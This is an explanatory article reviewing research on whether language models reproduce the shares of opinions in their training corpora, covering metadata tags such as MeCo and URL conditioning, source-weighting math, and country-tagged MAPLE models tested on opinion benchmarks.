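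The news figures come from a second check that uses provenance metadata. Ceron and colleagues matched documents' web addresses to 94 American news outlets and labelled each outlet by whether more of its articles leaned left or right. In the three datasets with web addresses, left-leaning outlets supplied between 80% and 86% of the matched documents. The researchers treat this as independent confirmation of the skew, but the evidence seems fairly weak, because 74 of the 94 outlets count as left-leaning. If every outlet contributed equally, the left-leaning share would be 79%. The check also covers only documents that the classifier had already labelled left- or right-leaning. The researchers couldn't run it on the Pile or the post-training data, which lack web addresses.

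For individual policies, they use a stance score:

stance = (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*)

The stance score is (*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*), where *S* is the number of documents that support a policy and *O* is the number that oppose it. It runs from −1 (all oppose) to 1 (all support), and the supporting share of the documents that take a side is (1 + stance)/2. In the Pile sample, 1,061 documents support more environmental protection and 313 oppose it, so the stance is 0.54 and the supporting share is 77%. On restricting migration, 459 support and 533 oppose, so the stance is −0.07 and the supporting share is 46%. These shares are much closer to what opinion calibration needs than an overall left-to-right ratio, although they still count documents instead of people.

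### Why a high correlation doesn't show calibration

Ceron and colleagues then compared the corpora with the models. They took 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites and sampled 2,160 answers per statement, using different wordings and instructions. They averaged the answers to get each model's stance on eight broad policy issues, such as migration, the environment and welfare. Across these issues, the models' stances had an average correlation of 0.88 with those in their training data.

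That average covers seven pairs of models and datasets, five of them from the OLMo 3 family. Each correlation is calculated from only eight points. The correlation is 0.88 for Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia and the Pile it is 0.66, and the interval includes zero, partly because Pythia gave many invalid answers.

Even a perfectly correlated model can be badly calibrated, because correlation doesn't measure how far the model's shares are from the corpus's. Suppose the supporting shares in a corpus are 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% on four issues. A model with shares of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% and a model with shares of 48%, 50%, 52% and 54% both have a correlation of exactly 1 with the corpus, although the first exaggerates every majority and the second shows every issue as nearly evenly split. The models' stances also measure how consistently a model agrees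 with statements on one side of an issue, not what share of a population supports that side.

The correlation is also weak evidence that a particular corpus caused a model's stances. The four pretraining datasets correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, and RefinedWeb and the Pile at 0.997. A model trained on RefinedWeb but not the Pile would therefore correlate almost equally well with both. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their results are associations and don't show what changing the data would do.

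### Closer to the public or to the training data?

The Supreme Court study by Xu and colleagues has a survey, training text and model answers for the same 32 cases. For each case, they searched five corpora for keywords and had Llama-3-70B score how strongly each document supported the ruling. The lethal injection search, for example, found 206 documents in Dolma. They also sampled 30 answers per case from each of eight models.

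OLMo-Instruct's answers correlate with Dolma's leanings at 0.63, so those leanings account for about 40% of the variation in the answers. This is a much weaker relationship than Ceron and colleagues found for OLMo 3, perhaps because averaging over eight broad issues hides differences that appear on 32 specific questions.

A higher correlation with the corpus than with the public could be due to chance, so Xu and colleagues tested whether the difference was significant. GPT-4o and both OLMo models matched Dolma and two similar corpora significantly better than they matched the surveyed public. Llama-3-70B's correlation was 0.53 with RedPajama, an approximation of its training data, and 0.48 with Democratic respondents, which was not a significant difference. An older model, T0, correlated significantly only with the public as a whole, and another, BLOOMZ, did not correlate significantly with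 the corpora that approximate its training data.

Only the two OLMo models were trained on the exact corpus used in the comparison. OpenAI doesn't disclose GPT-4o's training data, so the model probably matches Dolma because large collections of web text generally resemble each other. The study is good evidence that some models resemble web text more than they resemble the public, but it compares average stances, so it can't show how accurately a model reproduces the share of each view in its corpus. An average of 3 out of 5 could mean that every document is neutral, or that half strongly support a ruling and half strongly oppose it.

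### What a model should learn from mixed text

As the earlier example of a 60/40 split showed, a model's average loss is lowest when its probabilities match the shares in its corpus. The same holds for any number of views. If a share *p*ᵢ of documents continue with view *i* after some opening words, and the model gives that view a probability of *q*ᵢ, its average loss is

−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ + Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

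The term −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ depends only on the corpus, so training can't change it. The remaining term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when every *q*ᵢ equals *p*ᵢ and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest only when the model's shares match those in the corpus.

This argument assumes that the model can represent the right probabilities and that training finds them. But small errors raise the loss very little. With the 60/40 split, a model that gives 55/45 has a loss only 0.005 above the minimum, compared with 0.31 for one that gives 90/10. Training therefore does much less to correct errors of a few percentage points than to correct gross errors, and the relevant sentences are a very small part of the corpus.

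The argument also applies separately to each opening. A model may learn that 80% of posts on a cycling forum support car-free streets and that 30% of posts on a shopkeepers' forum do. A multiple-choice survey question resembles neither forum, and the loss does not determine how the model should combine the two percentages when it answers. Tags are of interest partly because they would at least make the source an explicit part of the opening.

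### What happens with contradictory training data

Researchers can test frequency matching by writing contradictory text themselves, so that they know the exact share of each claim. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, invented 2,000 people and gave 1,000 of them two biographies that disagreed about the person's university or employer. They continued pretraining four models on these biographies. They then gave each model the start of a biography and measured the probabilities it gave to the two answers.

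| Model | One version | The contradictory version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.37 | 0.37 |

On average, two equally frequent claims received almost equal probabilities, as the theory predicts. The rest of the probability went to other answers.

On individual prompts, the match was much worse. In GPT-2 XL, the average absolute gap between the two answers' probabilities was 0.27, and it rose to about 0.36 with wordings that were not in the training text. A typical prompt had probabilities more like 0.56 and 0.29 than 0.43 and 0.41. Each version was more probable about as often as the other, so the gaps cancelled out in the average. Which version was more probable often depended on the wording of the prompt. Across five wordings, each version was more probable at least once for 49% of the people in GPT-2 XL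 and for 65% to 69% in the other three models.

An opinion benchmark that averaged over many questions in this way could make a model look well calibrated even if it was far off on most of them. Averaging the distances for individual questions avoids this. The experiment also used only two documents per person, repeated 20 to 40 times. A widely discussed opinion appears in thousands of different documents, which might produce steadier probabilities.

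A view's share in the model depends on more than its frequency in the corpus. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, they followed a single false rule for each type of problem, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*. A model that only matched frequencies would assign the correct solution a probability of 50% in both cases.

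The largest of these models, with 86 million parameters, assigned the correct solution 48.8% of the probability against the consistent rule, or 49.3% when all the solutions were equally long. Against random errors, it assigned the correct solution 59.0%. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern on new problems, with 49% to 51% against a consistent rule and 54% to 57% against random errors. The correct solution's share of the probability can differ more from its share of the corpus when it is in the minority. With four random errors for every correct solution, correct text was 20% of the corpus but received 36% of the probability, or 31% for solutions of equal length.

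So a false claim that always takes the same form keeps its full share, while false claims that vary unpredictably lose some of theirs. A similar effect is conceivable for opinions, though nobody seems to have tested it. People who want to keep current access may all repeat the same slogan, while people who want a compromise may each propose a different exemption, for deliveries, taxis or residents with limited mobility. If models handle opinions as they handled these arithmetic solutions, the compromise view would lose share even if both groups wrote equally often.

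Variety also makes a view's share harder to measure. Krestnikov's 59.0% counts every wrong answer the error generator could have produced. Comparing the correct solution with only the wrong answer that appeared in the corpus gives 77.6%, because the model spreads probability over similar wrong answers it never saw. Similarly, a researcher who checked only the probability of "exempt taxis" would underestimate the probability a model gives to exemptions in general.

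When Krestnikov also made the form of the error predictable from a digit in the problem, the correct solution's share fell to between 43% and 45%. Provenance tags would also make text more predictable, but the comparison is loose because the digit determined which wrong answer would appear, not whether the answer would be wrong. Krestnikov cautions that the lower share may reflect reduced confidence in the correct answer rather than a shift towards the false one.

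The closest experiment on actual opinions used post-training. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, took opposite sides. They trained three base models on reworded versions of the questions and varied the proportion of examples with one group's answer from 0% to 100%. They then calculated how many of the models' answers matched each group's majority, excluding answers that matched neither.

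On questions that the training data covered, the models exaggerated the imbalance. In eight of nine combinations of model and group pair, the more common side's share of the answers exceeded its share of the training examples by an average of 11 to 15 percentage points. Some exaggeration is inevitable when researchers count only a model's most probable answer, because an answer with 70% probability would be counted every time. But the exaggeration remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities. It also appeared with plain supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same kind of loss as pretraining.

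On questions the training data didn't cover, the models still moved towards the more common side, but in eight of nine combinations they fell 4 to 18 points short of that side's share. The models were already pretrained and learned from at most about 2,500 reworded questions, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to pretraining on trillions of words. If the pattern does carry over, a model would overstate the majority's share in its corpus on the questions people write about most, and understate it on questions where the model has to generalise.

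## How metadata tags enter pretraining and what happens when they are missing

In an ordinary training corpus, only the wording distinguishes a post on a cycling forum from one on a shopkeepers' forum. Metadata conditioning adds the source to the start of each document. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on text that always began with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a section of Reddit. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a frightening scene after the code for horror stories and a product review after the code for reviews. For some documents the code was the web address, and users could later enter addresses the model had never seen.

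CTRL is designed to take a control code before every input. Chatbot users rarely supply one and survey questions don't include one, so a practical method also has to work on text without codes.

### The MeCo recipe

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, proposed a method that works both ways. They call it "metadata conditioning then cooldown", or MeCo, and it has four steps:

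1. Cut each document's web address down to the domain, so that every article on English Wikipedia gets the same tag.
2. Write "URL:", the domain and a blank line in front of the document.
3. Train the model to predict the next token as usual, but calculate the loss only on the document's own tokens.
4. After 90% of training, remove the tags and train on plain documents for the last 10%. This is the cooldown.

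A post from the tagged stage would look something like this:

```
URL: (domain of a cycling forum)                     read only

The council should close more streets to cars ...    read and predicted
```

If a document has source *s* and tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, its loss in the tagged stage is

−Σ ln p(*x*ₜ | *s*, *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁)

and its loss in the cooldown is the same without the *s*. The cooldown carries on from the tagged stage with the same learning-rate schedule, and in the main experiments it used documents that the model hadn't seen before.

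Gao and colleagues left the tags out of the loss because predicting them slightly lowered test scores in early trials. *Step 3.5 Flash* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a released 196-billion-parameter model trained with tags that give each document's content type, language, domain and source. Its developers included the tags in the loss for roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, then stopped because they assumed the model had learned to use them.

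In theory, this choice affects what a model learns. The loss on a tag and its document together is −ln p(*s*) − ln p(text | *s*), so a model that predicts tags learns both how common each source is in the corpus and what each source contains. In the tagged stage of MeCo, a model learns only what each source contains. Huang and colleagues' account of the tags includes no comparison with an untagged model, so it shows that tagging is practical at a large scale but not what the tags contributed.

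### What MeCo improved

In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained 1.6-billion-parameter models on DCLM, a filtered web corpus. They tested the models on ten sets of knowledge and reasoning questions, with five worked examples and no tags in each prompt.

| Training | Tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Untagged | 160 billion | 55.7 |
| Untagged, longer | 240 billion | 56.7 |
| MeCo | 160 billion | 56.7 |
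| Tags removed from a random 10% of the text | 160 billion | 56.4 |
| Tagged throughout | 160 billion | 50.3 |

MeCo matched the longer untagged run with 33% less data. It improved scores by 0.6 points for models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and by 0.2 points for a model with 600 million. On two other corpora, it improved scores by 1.1 points (C4) and 0.8 points (RefinedWeb).

Gao and colleagues had the resources to train each model only once. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last tenth of the untagged run with three different sets of documents, and the average score varied by about 0.1 points. This probably underestimates the noise, because the three runs shared the first 90% of training. Still, MeCo scored higher on all three corpora and at all four sizes, so the benefit is probably real, although a difference of 0.2 points could be chance.

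The model trained with tags throughout did badly because it had never seen a document without one. The gap between it and the untagged model varied widely by test. It scored 37.2 to the untagged model's 64.8 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, but was only 1.4 points behind on a test of physical common sense. Its answers to a survey without tags would partly reflect the unfamiliar format. A fairly short cooldown fixes this. The average score was 56.7 with a 10% cooldown, 56.8 with 20%, and 56.2 with 30%.

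MeCo didn't make the model better at predicting text. Gao and colleagues measured perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better) on new documents and got 13.2 for the untagged model, 13.3 for MeCo and 12.9 for the longer untagged run. Opinion calibration depends on the probabilities a model gives to different statements, so higher scores on knowledge tests are weak evidence that its opinion shares will be more accurate.

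### Changing the address

After the cooldown, a MeCo model works without tags but still responds to them. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable address for each test, such as a fictional quiz site for a set of science questions. The made-up addresses raised MeCo's average from 56.7 to 57.2, while the untagged model's average only went from 55.7 to 55.8. The model had therefore learned to use addresses during training. (This comparison needs models trained with and without tags, which is why Mukherjee and colleagues varied tags in training and at inference separately.)

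Real addresses had larger effects when the prompts contained no worked examples. MeCo scored 54.7 on CommonsenseQA without an address, 60.9 with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6 with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. Wikipedia's address also made the model's output much less toxic.

So an address can change what a model writes, but these tests don't show whether the model expresses views in the right proportions. A model could sound like 4chan while expressing some of its users' views far too often. To find out, someone would have to measure how often each view appears in a site's posts and compare that with how often the model expresses it when given the site's address.

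Gao and colleagues also replaced every domain with a random string of characters, and the average score was still 56.7. The tags can therefore help in training without being meaningful, as long as they show which documents share a domain. Broader groups worked less well, though, as tags with only the last part of the domain, such as "org", gave 56.2.

With random strings as tags, a model could probably still learn that one forum mostly supports car-free streets and another mostly opposes them. But it couldn't interpret a string it had never seen, whereas a readable address for a new Utrecht newspaper might at least resemble those of other Dutch newspapers.

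That matters because most websites are small. Even English Wikipedia, the most common domain in DCLM, supplies only 0.256% of the documents. The 98% of domains with no more than about 100 documents each together supply about 35% of the text. A site with 80 documents on all subjects might have one about car-free streets, or none. A model can't learn how opinions are distributed on such a site from that site alone, so it would have to generalise from similar sites.

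### Which tags speed up training

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared three kinds of tags: full web addresses, quality scores that rate how educational a page is, and topic and format labels with 576 possible combinations. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. They left the tags off a random 10% of the documents throughout training instead of using a cooldown.

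Only web addresses sped up training. With five worked examples per prompt, the model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the average score that the model trained without tags reached at 100 billion. Adding quality scores to the addresses cancelled the benefit. The final average was 47.8 with addresses alone, 46.7 with no tags, and 46.1 with both addresses and quality scores.

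The benefit also depended on the length of the prompt. Without worked examples, the model with addresses scored 46.9, barely above the untagged model's 46.7. This comparison is more relevant because researchers usually ask survey questions without worked examples.

Fan and colleagues also tried the MeCo recipe and found no improvement over the untagged model. They suggest this may be because they used different data, models and testing software. Two groups have now found that addresses help, but they disagree about whether the version with a cooldown does.

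A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that other tags can help if they are detailed enough. The detailed quality scores had two digits instead of one. For the detailed topic labels, a language model wrote its own description of each document instead of choosing from a list. The untagged model's average was again 46.7.

| Tag in front of the document | Average score |
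|---|---|
| Web address | 47.7 |
| Quality score, coarse | 46.6 |
| Quality score, fine | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, coarse | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, fine | 47.3 |
| Five new tokens, the same for every document | 47.1 |

Putting an address and a fine quality score in front of the same document sped up early training, but made no lasting difference.

The five new tokens in the last row of the table contained no information about any document, but they raised the test score by about 0.4 points, compared with 1.0 for addresses. The model seems to have used the tokens to sort documents by quality on its own. A higher test score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what each source tends to contain.

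Fan and colleagues also split the addresses into parts. The domain alone gave 47.2 and the path after the domain gave 46.9, so both parts contribute. The full address made the training loss fall faster, which they attribute to copying, because the path often contains words from the article.

Copying could be a bigger problem for opinions. If an address ends in "ban-cars-from-the-centre", the model can infer the article's view from the tag. Training would then put less pressure on the model to learn how often the site publishes that view. Tags with only the domain, as in MeCo, don't reveal an individual article's view, so they are probably better for learning opinion distributions.

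### Turning up the effect of a tag

A method called classifier-free guidance can exaggerate a tag's effect. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues calculated each token's probability with and without the tag, and combined the two:

p(token) ∝ p₀(token) × (p_tag(token) / p₀(token))^γ

Here p₀ is the probability without the tag and p_tag is the probability with it. The tag has no effect when γ is 0, its normal effect when γ is 1, and an exaggerated effect when γ is greater than 1.

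At γ = 1.5, a language model judge gave higher ratings to the tagged models' text on health and history. Very high values of γ produced nonsense. At γ = 4, with a tag for a personal blog about fashion and beauty, one model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "he wore too much jewelry".

Guidance is a bad idea for measuring opinions. Suppose a model puts support for car-free streets at 60% without a tag and 80% with the tag of a cycling forum. If support and opposition are the only two views and each is a single token, γ = 1.5 raises support to 87% and γ = 4 raises it to 99%. If the forum's real share is 80%, guidance turns a calibrated answer into one that understates disagreement. Fan and colleagues warn that the results are no longer faithful probabilities.

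### Why tags don't correct the overall shares

When there is no tag, the model has to work out from the prompt what kind of text it is continuing. Let *x* be the words of the prompt, *v* a view and *s* a source. The probability that a text comes from source *s* and expresses view *v* is

p(*v*, *s* | *x*) = p(*v* | *x*, *s*) × p(*s* | *x*)

Every text has some source, so adding this up over all the sources gives the total probability of the view:

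p(*v* | *x*) = Σₛ p(*v* | *x*, *s*) × p(*s* | *x*)

So the untagged answer is the weighted average over groups described earlier, where each group is a source and its weight is the probability that the prompt came from that source. This is true of any collection of documents, tagged or not.

Take the earlier example of two forums, and suppose that 60% of the relevant posts come from the cycling forum.

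| | Share of posts | Support for car-free streets | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling forum | 60% | 80% | 48 points |
| Shopkeepers' forum | 40% | 30% | 12 points |
| Both together | 100% | 60% | 60 points |

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) used a similar formula in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* to explain how language models pick up a task from a few examples. They assumed an ideal learner, a model that fits its training text exactly. With the same assumption, we can work out how tags would affect the untagged answer.

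An ideal learner trained without tags gives support a probability of 60%, because 60% of the posts after these opening words support car-free streets. An ideal learner trained with MeCo learns 80% for one tag and 30% for the other. Its untagged answer is also 60%, because the cooldown uses untagged posts and 60% of those support car-free streets.

Tags let a model separate the sources, but they don't by themselves correct the mixture. If 40% of residents had opinions like the cycling forum's and 60% had opinions like the shopkeepers', total support among residents would be 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%. The tags don't include these weights, so someone has to supply them for the model to use them instead of the corpus's.

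This result holds only if the untagged documents have the same mix of sources as the rest of the corpus. That was roughly true for Gao and colleagues, who took the cooldown documents from DCLM as well. But developers often switch to a different dataset late in pretraining. If the cooldown text came mostly from the shopkeepers' forum, an ideal learner's untagged answer would move towards 30%. A model trained without tags would change in the same way if it finished training on the same text, so the tags wouldn't be responsible.

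Real models aren't ideal learners, and tagged training might make their untagged answers somewhat better or worse. But the perplexities of 13.2 and 13.3 are nearly identical, as we would expect if the tags made little difference to untagged predictions on average.

### How wording changes the weights

The weights also depend on how someone phrases the question. By Bayes' rule, the weight of a source is proportional to its share of the text multiplied by how likely it is to contain those words:

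p(*s* | *x*) ∝ p(*x* | *s*) × p(*s*)

Suppose a question mentions "customer parking", a phrase three times as common on the shopkeepers' forum as on the cycling forum. The weights of the cycling and shopkeepers' forums then change from 60:40 to 60:120, or one third and two thirds. If each forum's opinions stay the same, the untagged answer falls from 60% support to 47%. Such changes in the forums' weights could explain part of a model's sensitivity to the wording of survey questions.

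Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steerable by Design* that a few sentences in the style of Reddit can push an ordinary model into a "Reddit mode". Supplying a source tag prevents this, because the model doesn't have to guess the source. The researchers are mainly concerned that people could manipulate a model through its prompt, and their own model uses learned features of the text as tags instead of sources.

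Tags also let a researcher calculate the untagged answer explicitly. The researcher could put each source's tag in front of the question, record how probable the question and each view are, and add up the results using the formula. This would show the weight given to each source, which is hidden inside an ordinary model. Keskar and colleagues proposed a similar use of CTRL, to work out which part of its training data a text most resembles. The calculation would take a lot of computation with millions of domains but would be feasible with a few dozen groups of sources.

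### When the prompt is too short to reveal its source

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues tested whether training with tags makes a model worse at guessing the source when the tag is missing. They used artificial sequences of symbols so that they would know exactly which rules had produced each one.

Each sequence starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces the symbol with two or three new ones, other rules replace each of those, and so on for five levels. For each sequence, the researchers randomly chose one of two sets of rules at each level. The 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations are separate grammars, which represent different sources.

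A tag's labels show which set of rules applied at each level. The researchers trained models with tags that showed zero, one, three or all five labels. Half of the training sequences had these tags, and the other half had blank placeholders. Training had no separate cooldown, and as in MeCo, the models didn't have to predict the tags.

The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a new sequence, without a tag, and had it generate the rest. They counted how often the completed sequence was grammatical, meaning that the rules could have produced it.

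| Labels in the tag | 1 token | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| One | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Three | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Five | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

With five-token prompts, accuracy was 0.81 without tags, 0.07 with three labels and 0.00 with all five. With ten-token prompts, the three-label model was slightly ahead of the untagged one. The five-label model was still behind at ten tokens but had caught up by 25.

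To test whether the models had identified the grammar of a text, Higuchi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the labels from the models' internal activations. After five tokens, the classifiers did little better than chance on the models trained with three or five labels, but notably better on the untagged model. The difference had mostly disappeared after 50 to 100 tokens.

They explain this with the same weighted average. Tagged training makes it easier to learn what each grammar produces, which is p(*v* | *x*, *s*) in the notation above. But it trains the model less on inferring the grammar, so the model becomes worse at p(*s* | *x*). A long prompt makes the grammar easy to infer, and the model then predicts better because it has learned each grammar better.

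*Beyond URLs* reports some evidence from real text that fits this account. Fan and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which of 13 authors wrote a Guardian article, using models' internal activations after up to 100 tokens. The classifiers did better with a model trained on text tagged with web addresses than with one trained on untagged text. A hundred tokens is long compared with the prompts in Higuchi and colleagues' experiment, so tagged training may help a model recognise a source once it has read enough text.

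### Unchanged loss and calibration

Higuchi and colleagues found that training with tags had almost no effect on the models' average predictions when the tags were missing. At position 5 in the sequence, the untagged model's loss was 0.8867 and the five-label model's was 0.8866. At position 50, the losses were 0.7483 and 0.7479. The tagged models had much lower losses when they received the tags.

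Calibration error without tags also showed no significant difference. This was calibration in the usual machine-learning sense, not opinion calibration.

These results are hard to reconcile with the collapse on five-token prompts. If a model predicts the sixth to tenth tokens as well as the untagged model does, and samples them from its predicted probabilities, the sampled tokens should be about as good as real ones. Its accuracy with a five-token prompt should then be about the same as with a ten-token prompt, but the five-label model scored 0.00 with five tokens and 0.74 with ten.

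One possible explanation is that the models always picked the most probable token instead of sampling. That would also explain why even the untagged model scored exactly 0 with one-token prompts. With this method, a tiny change in the probabilities can produce a completely different sequence. If the models did use it, the fall from 0.81 to 0.00 greatly exaggerates how much the probabilities changed. The classifier results don't depend on how the models generated their sequences, so they are better evidence that tagged training makes it harder to guess the source from a short prompt.

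### Short survey questions

None of these studies measured opinions, so any conclusion about surveys is an inference. Gao and colleagues, like both studies led by Fan, used tests of knowledge and reasoning, and Higuchi and colleagues used meaningless symbols.

A survey question such as "Should the city expand its car-free streets?" is short and neutral, so it gives few clues about its source. If tagged training makes a model worse at inferring sources from short prompts, the model could put too much weight on one forum. With weights of 90:10 instead of 60:40, its untagged answer would be 75% support instead of 60%, even if its estimates of opinion in each forum were exact. Weights of 10:90 would give 35%.

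As with the contradictory biographies, such errors could cancel out in an average over many questions. Their effect could also depend on the method of measurement, because small errors in the probabilities would have little effect on letter probabilities or on a large sample of answers but could change which answer is most probable.

A longer prompt may not solve the problem. In Higuchi and colleagues' experiment, each sequence had one correct grammar, and a longer prompt helped the model find it. Xie and colleagues likewise found that more and longer examples help a model identify the hidden concept behind a prompt. But a survey of residents has no single correct source. If a researcher added five example answers in the style of the cycling forum, the model might get better at recognising the forum and give 80% support, which would move its estimate further from the residents' 50%.

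There are also reasons to think the problem would be small in practice. When prompts were five tokens long, tags with one label did not clearly harm Higuchi and colleagues' models, and a web domain probably reveals much less about a document than five labels reveal about an artificial sequence. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the model trained with URLs did no worse than the untagged model on prompts without worked examples. But those prompts contained whole test questions, and a knowledge question has the same correct answer whichever source the model infers.

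Gao and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could test this without training new ones. They could ask the MeCo model and the untagged model the same survey questions, without tags, and compare the distributions of answers. The 1.6-billion-parameter models may be too weak to answer multiple-choice surveys sensibly, but the 8-billion-parameter pair might do better. If the two models gave nearly the same distributions on short questions, it would be reasonable to treat missing tags as harmless. If the distributions differed a lot, researchers would need to supply a tag with every question or find another way to control the weights.

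## What source and country tags do to answers about opinions

The closest experiment to the question so far seems to be the one by Mukherjee and colleagues, who trained a family of models called MAPLE on tagged and untagged news. Their work is mostly about facts that differ between countries, but they also ran the models on two of the opinion benchmarks described earlier. The tests on facts help to interpret the results on opinions.

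### How the MAPLE experiment works

The articles come from News on the Web, a corpus of English-language news that records each article's web address and country. Mukherjee and colleagues trained 33 models with 500 million or 1 billion parameters from scratch, and two with 3 billion. Each model trained on 41.9 billion tokens. Local models saw news from one continent, while global models saw news from Africa, America, Asia and Europe. Each of the main tagged models has an untagged twin with the same architecture, corpus and training budget. The only difference is that the tagged model saw the address, country and continent at the top of each article.

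A tagged model could beat its untagged twin because it learned something from the tags during training, or it may just benefit from having a country's name in the prompt. To separate these effects, the researchers varied the tags used in training independently of those used at inference (when the model answers questions).

The test used questions whose correct answer depends on the country. One question asks which pair of programme names is most likely to appear in news about full-day kindergarten. The answer is "JK-SK" in Canada and "Pre-K-K" in the United States. The question doesn't name the country, so the model has to get it from the rest of the prompt. A model switches correctly if it prefers the Canadian answer with the Canadian prompt and the American answer with the American prompt. The table shows how often the global models did this on 1,700 pairs.

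| Tags in training | Tags at inference | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0% | 0% |
| Yes | No | 0% | 0% |
| No | Yes | 6.04% | 21.36% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.78% | 24.13% |

The zeros are inevitable because the two prompts are identical without tags. The last two rows matter most because both models get the same information in the prompt, so the difference comes from training with tags. That difference is 1.74 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.77 for the larger one.

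Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the benefit of tagged training grows with model size. The benefit does grow in percentage points, but relative to the untagged model it shrinks from 29% to 13%. The prompts also differed between the two sizes. The smaller model's example prompt described the question as being about Sri Lanka, while the larger model's instructed it to answer for Sri Lanka and "not a different country". The stronger instruction could explain some of the jump from 6% to 21%. Both prompts named the country in an ordinary sentence as well as in the tags, which made the comparison fair to the untagged models.

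The rates are still low, so the comparison between twins is more convincing than the level either of them reached. Flipping a separate coin for each country would produce a correct switch on 25% of pairs and a wrong one on another 25%. Models tend to give the same answer to both prompts, so they aren't comparable with a coin, but 24% alone is weak evidence of local knowledge. On a stricter test, which requires ranking the correct answer first among all four options for both countries, the larger tagged model succeeded on 8.8% of pairs.

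### Results on two opinion benchmarks

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested the models on GlobalOpinionQA and WorldValuesBench. The table shows how much better the tagged models did with tags in the prompt than the untagged models did without them. The chat versions are the same models after brief instruction training. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | GlobalOpinionQA, gain in accuracy (points) | WorldValuesBench, reduction in Wasserstein distance |
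|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, base | 1.3 (0.4 to 2.1) | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.05) |
| 1 billion, chat | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) | 0.01 (0.01 to 0.02) |
| 3 billion, base | 8.4 (7.3 to 9.6) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.01) |
| 3 billion, chat | 3.4 (2.5 to 4.3) | 0.02 (0.00 to 0.04) |

The larger base model improved a lot on one benchmark but not noticeably on the other. The intervals account only for the choice of test questions, not for how much retraining the models with a different random seed would change the results.

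The chat versions don't show the same growth with size. One possible reason is that the instruction training put randomly chosen country tags in front of general-purpose requests. Because those tags had nothing to do with the text below them, they could have trained the models to ignore tags. This explanation is speculative, and it doesn't fit the smaller model, whose gain in accuracy rose.

### What "accuracy" means for an opinion

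GlobalOpinionQA's creators scored models by the distance between whole distributions. An accuracy score instead needs one correct answer to each question for each country, and *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) uses the country's most common answer. In its example, 69% of respondents in Belgium choose C and 54% in France choose A, so C is correct for Belgium and A for France. Mukherjee and colleagues presumably use the same rule, since there is no other obvious way to mark an opinion right or wrong.

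If so, the 8.4 points mean that the tagged model picked the most common answer more often. The shares it assigns to each answer could still be badly wrong. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the real shares for a question on whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. The model rows below are hypothetical.

| | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Not a moral issue | Depends |
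|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, survey | 1% | 95% | 2% | 2% |
| Japan, survey | 67% | 6% | 25% | 2% |
| Untagged model, both countries | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Tagged model, Pakistan | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Tagged model, Japan | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

The untagged model gets the most common answer right for Japan and wrong for Pakistan, so its accuracy is 50%. The tagged model gets both right, so its accuracy is 100%. But with tags, the total variation distance from the survey falls only from 0.65 to 0.55 for Pakistan and stays at 0.32 for Japan. Accuracy doubled because ten percentage points moved from one answer to another for Pakistan, where the tagged model still puts opposition to drinking at 40%, compared with 95% in the survey.

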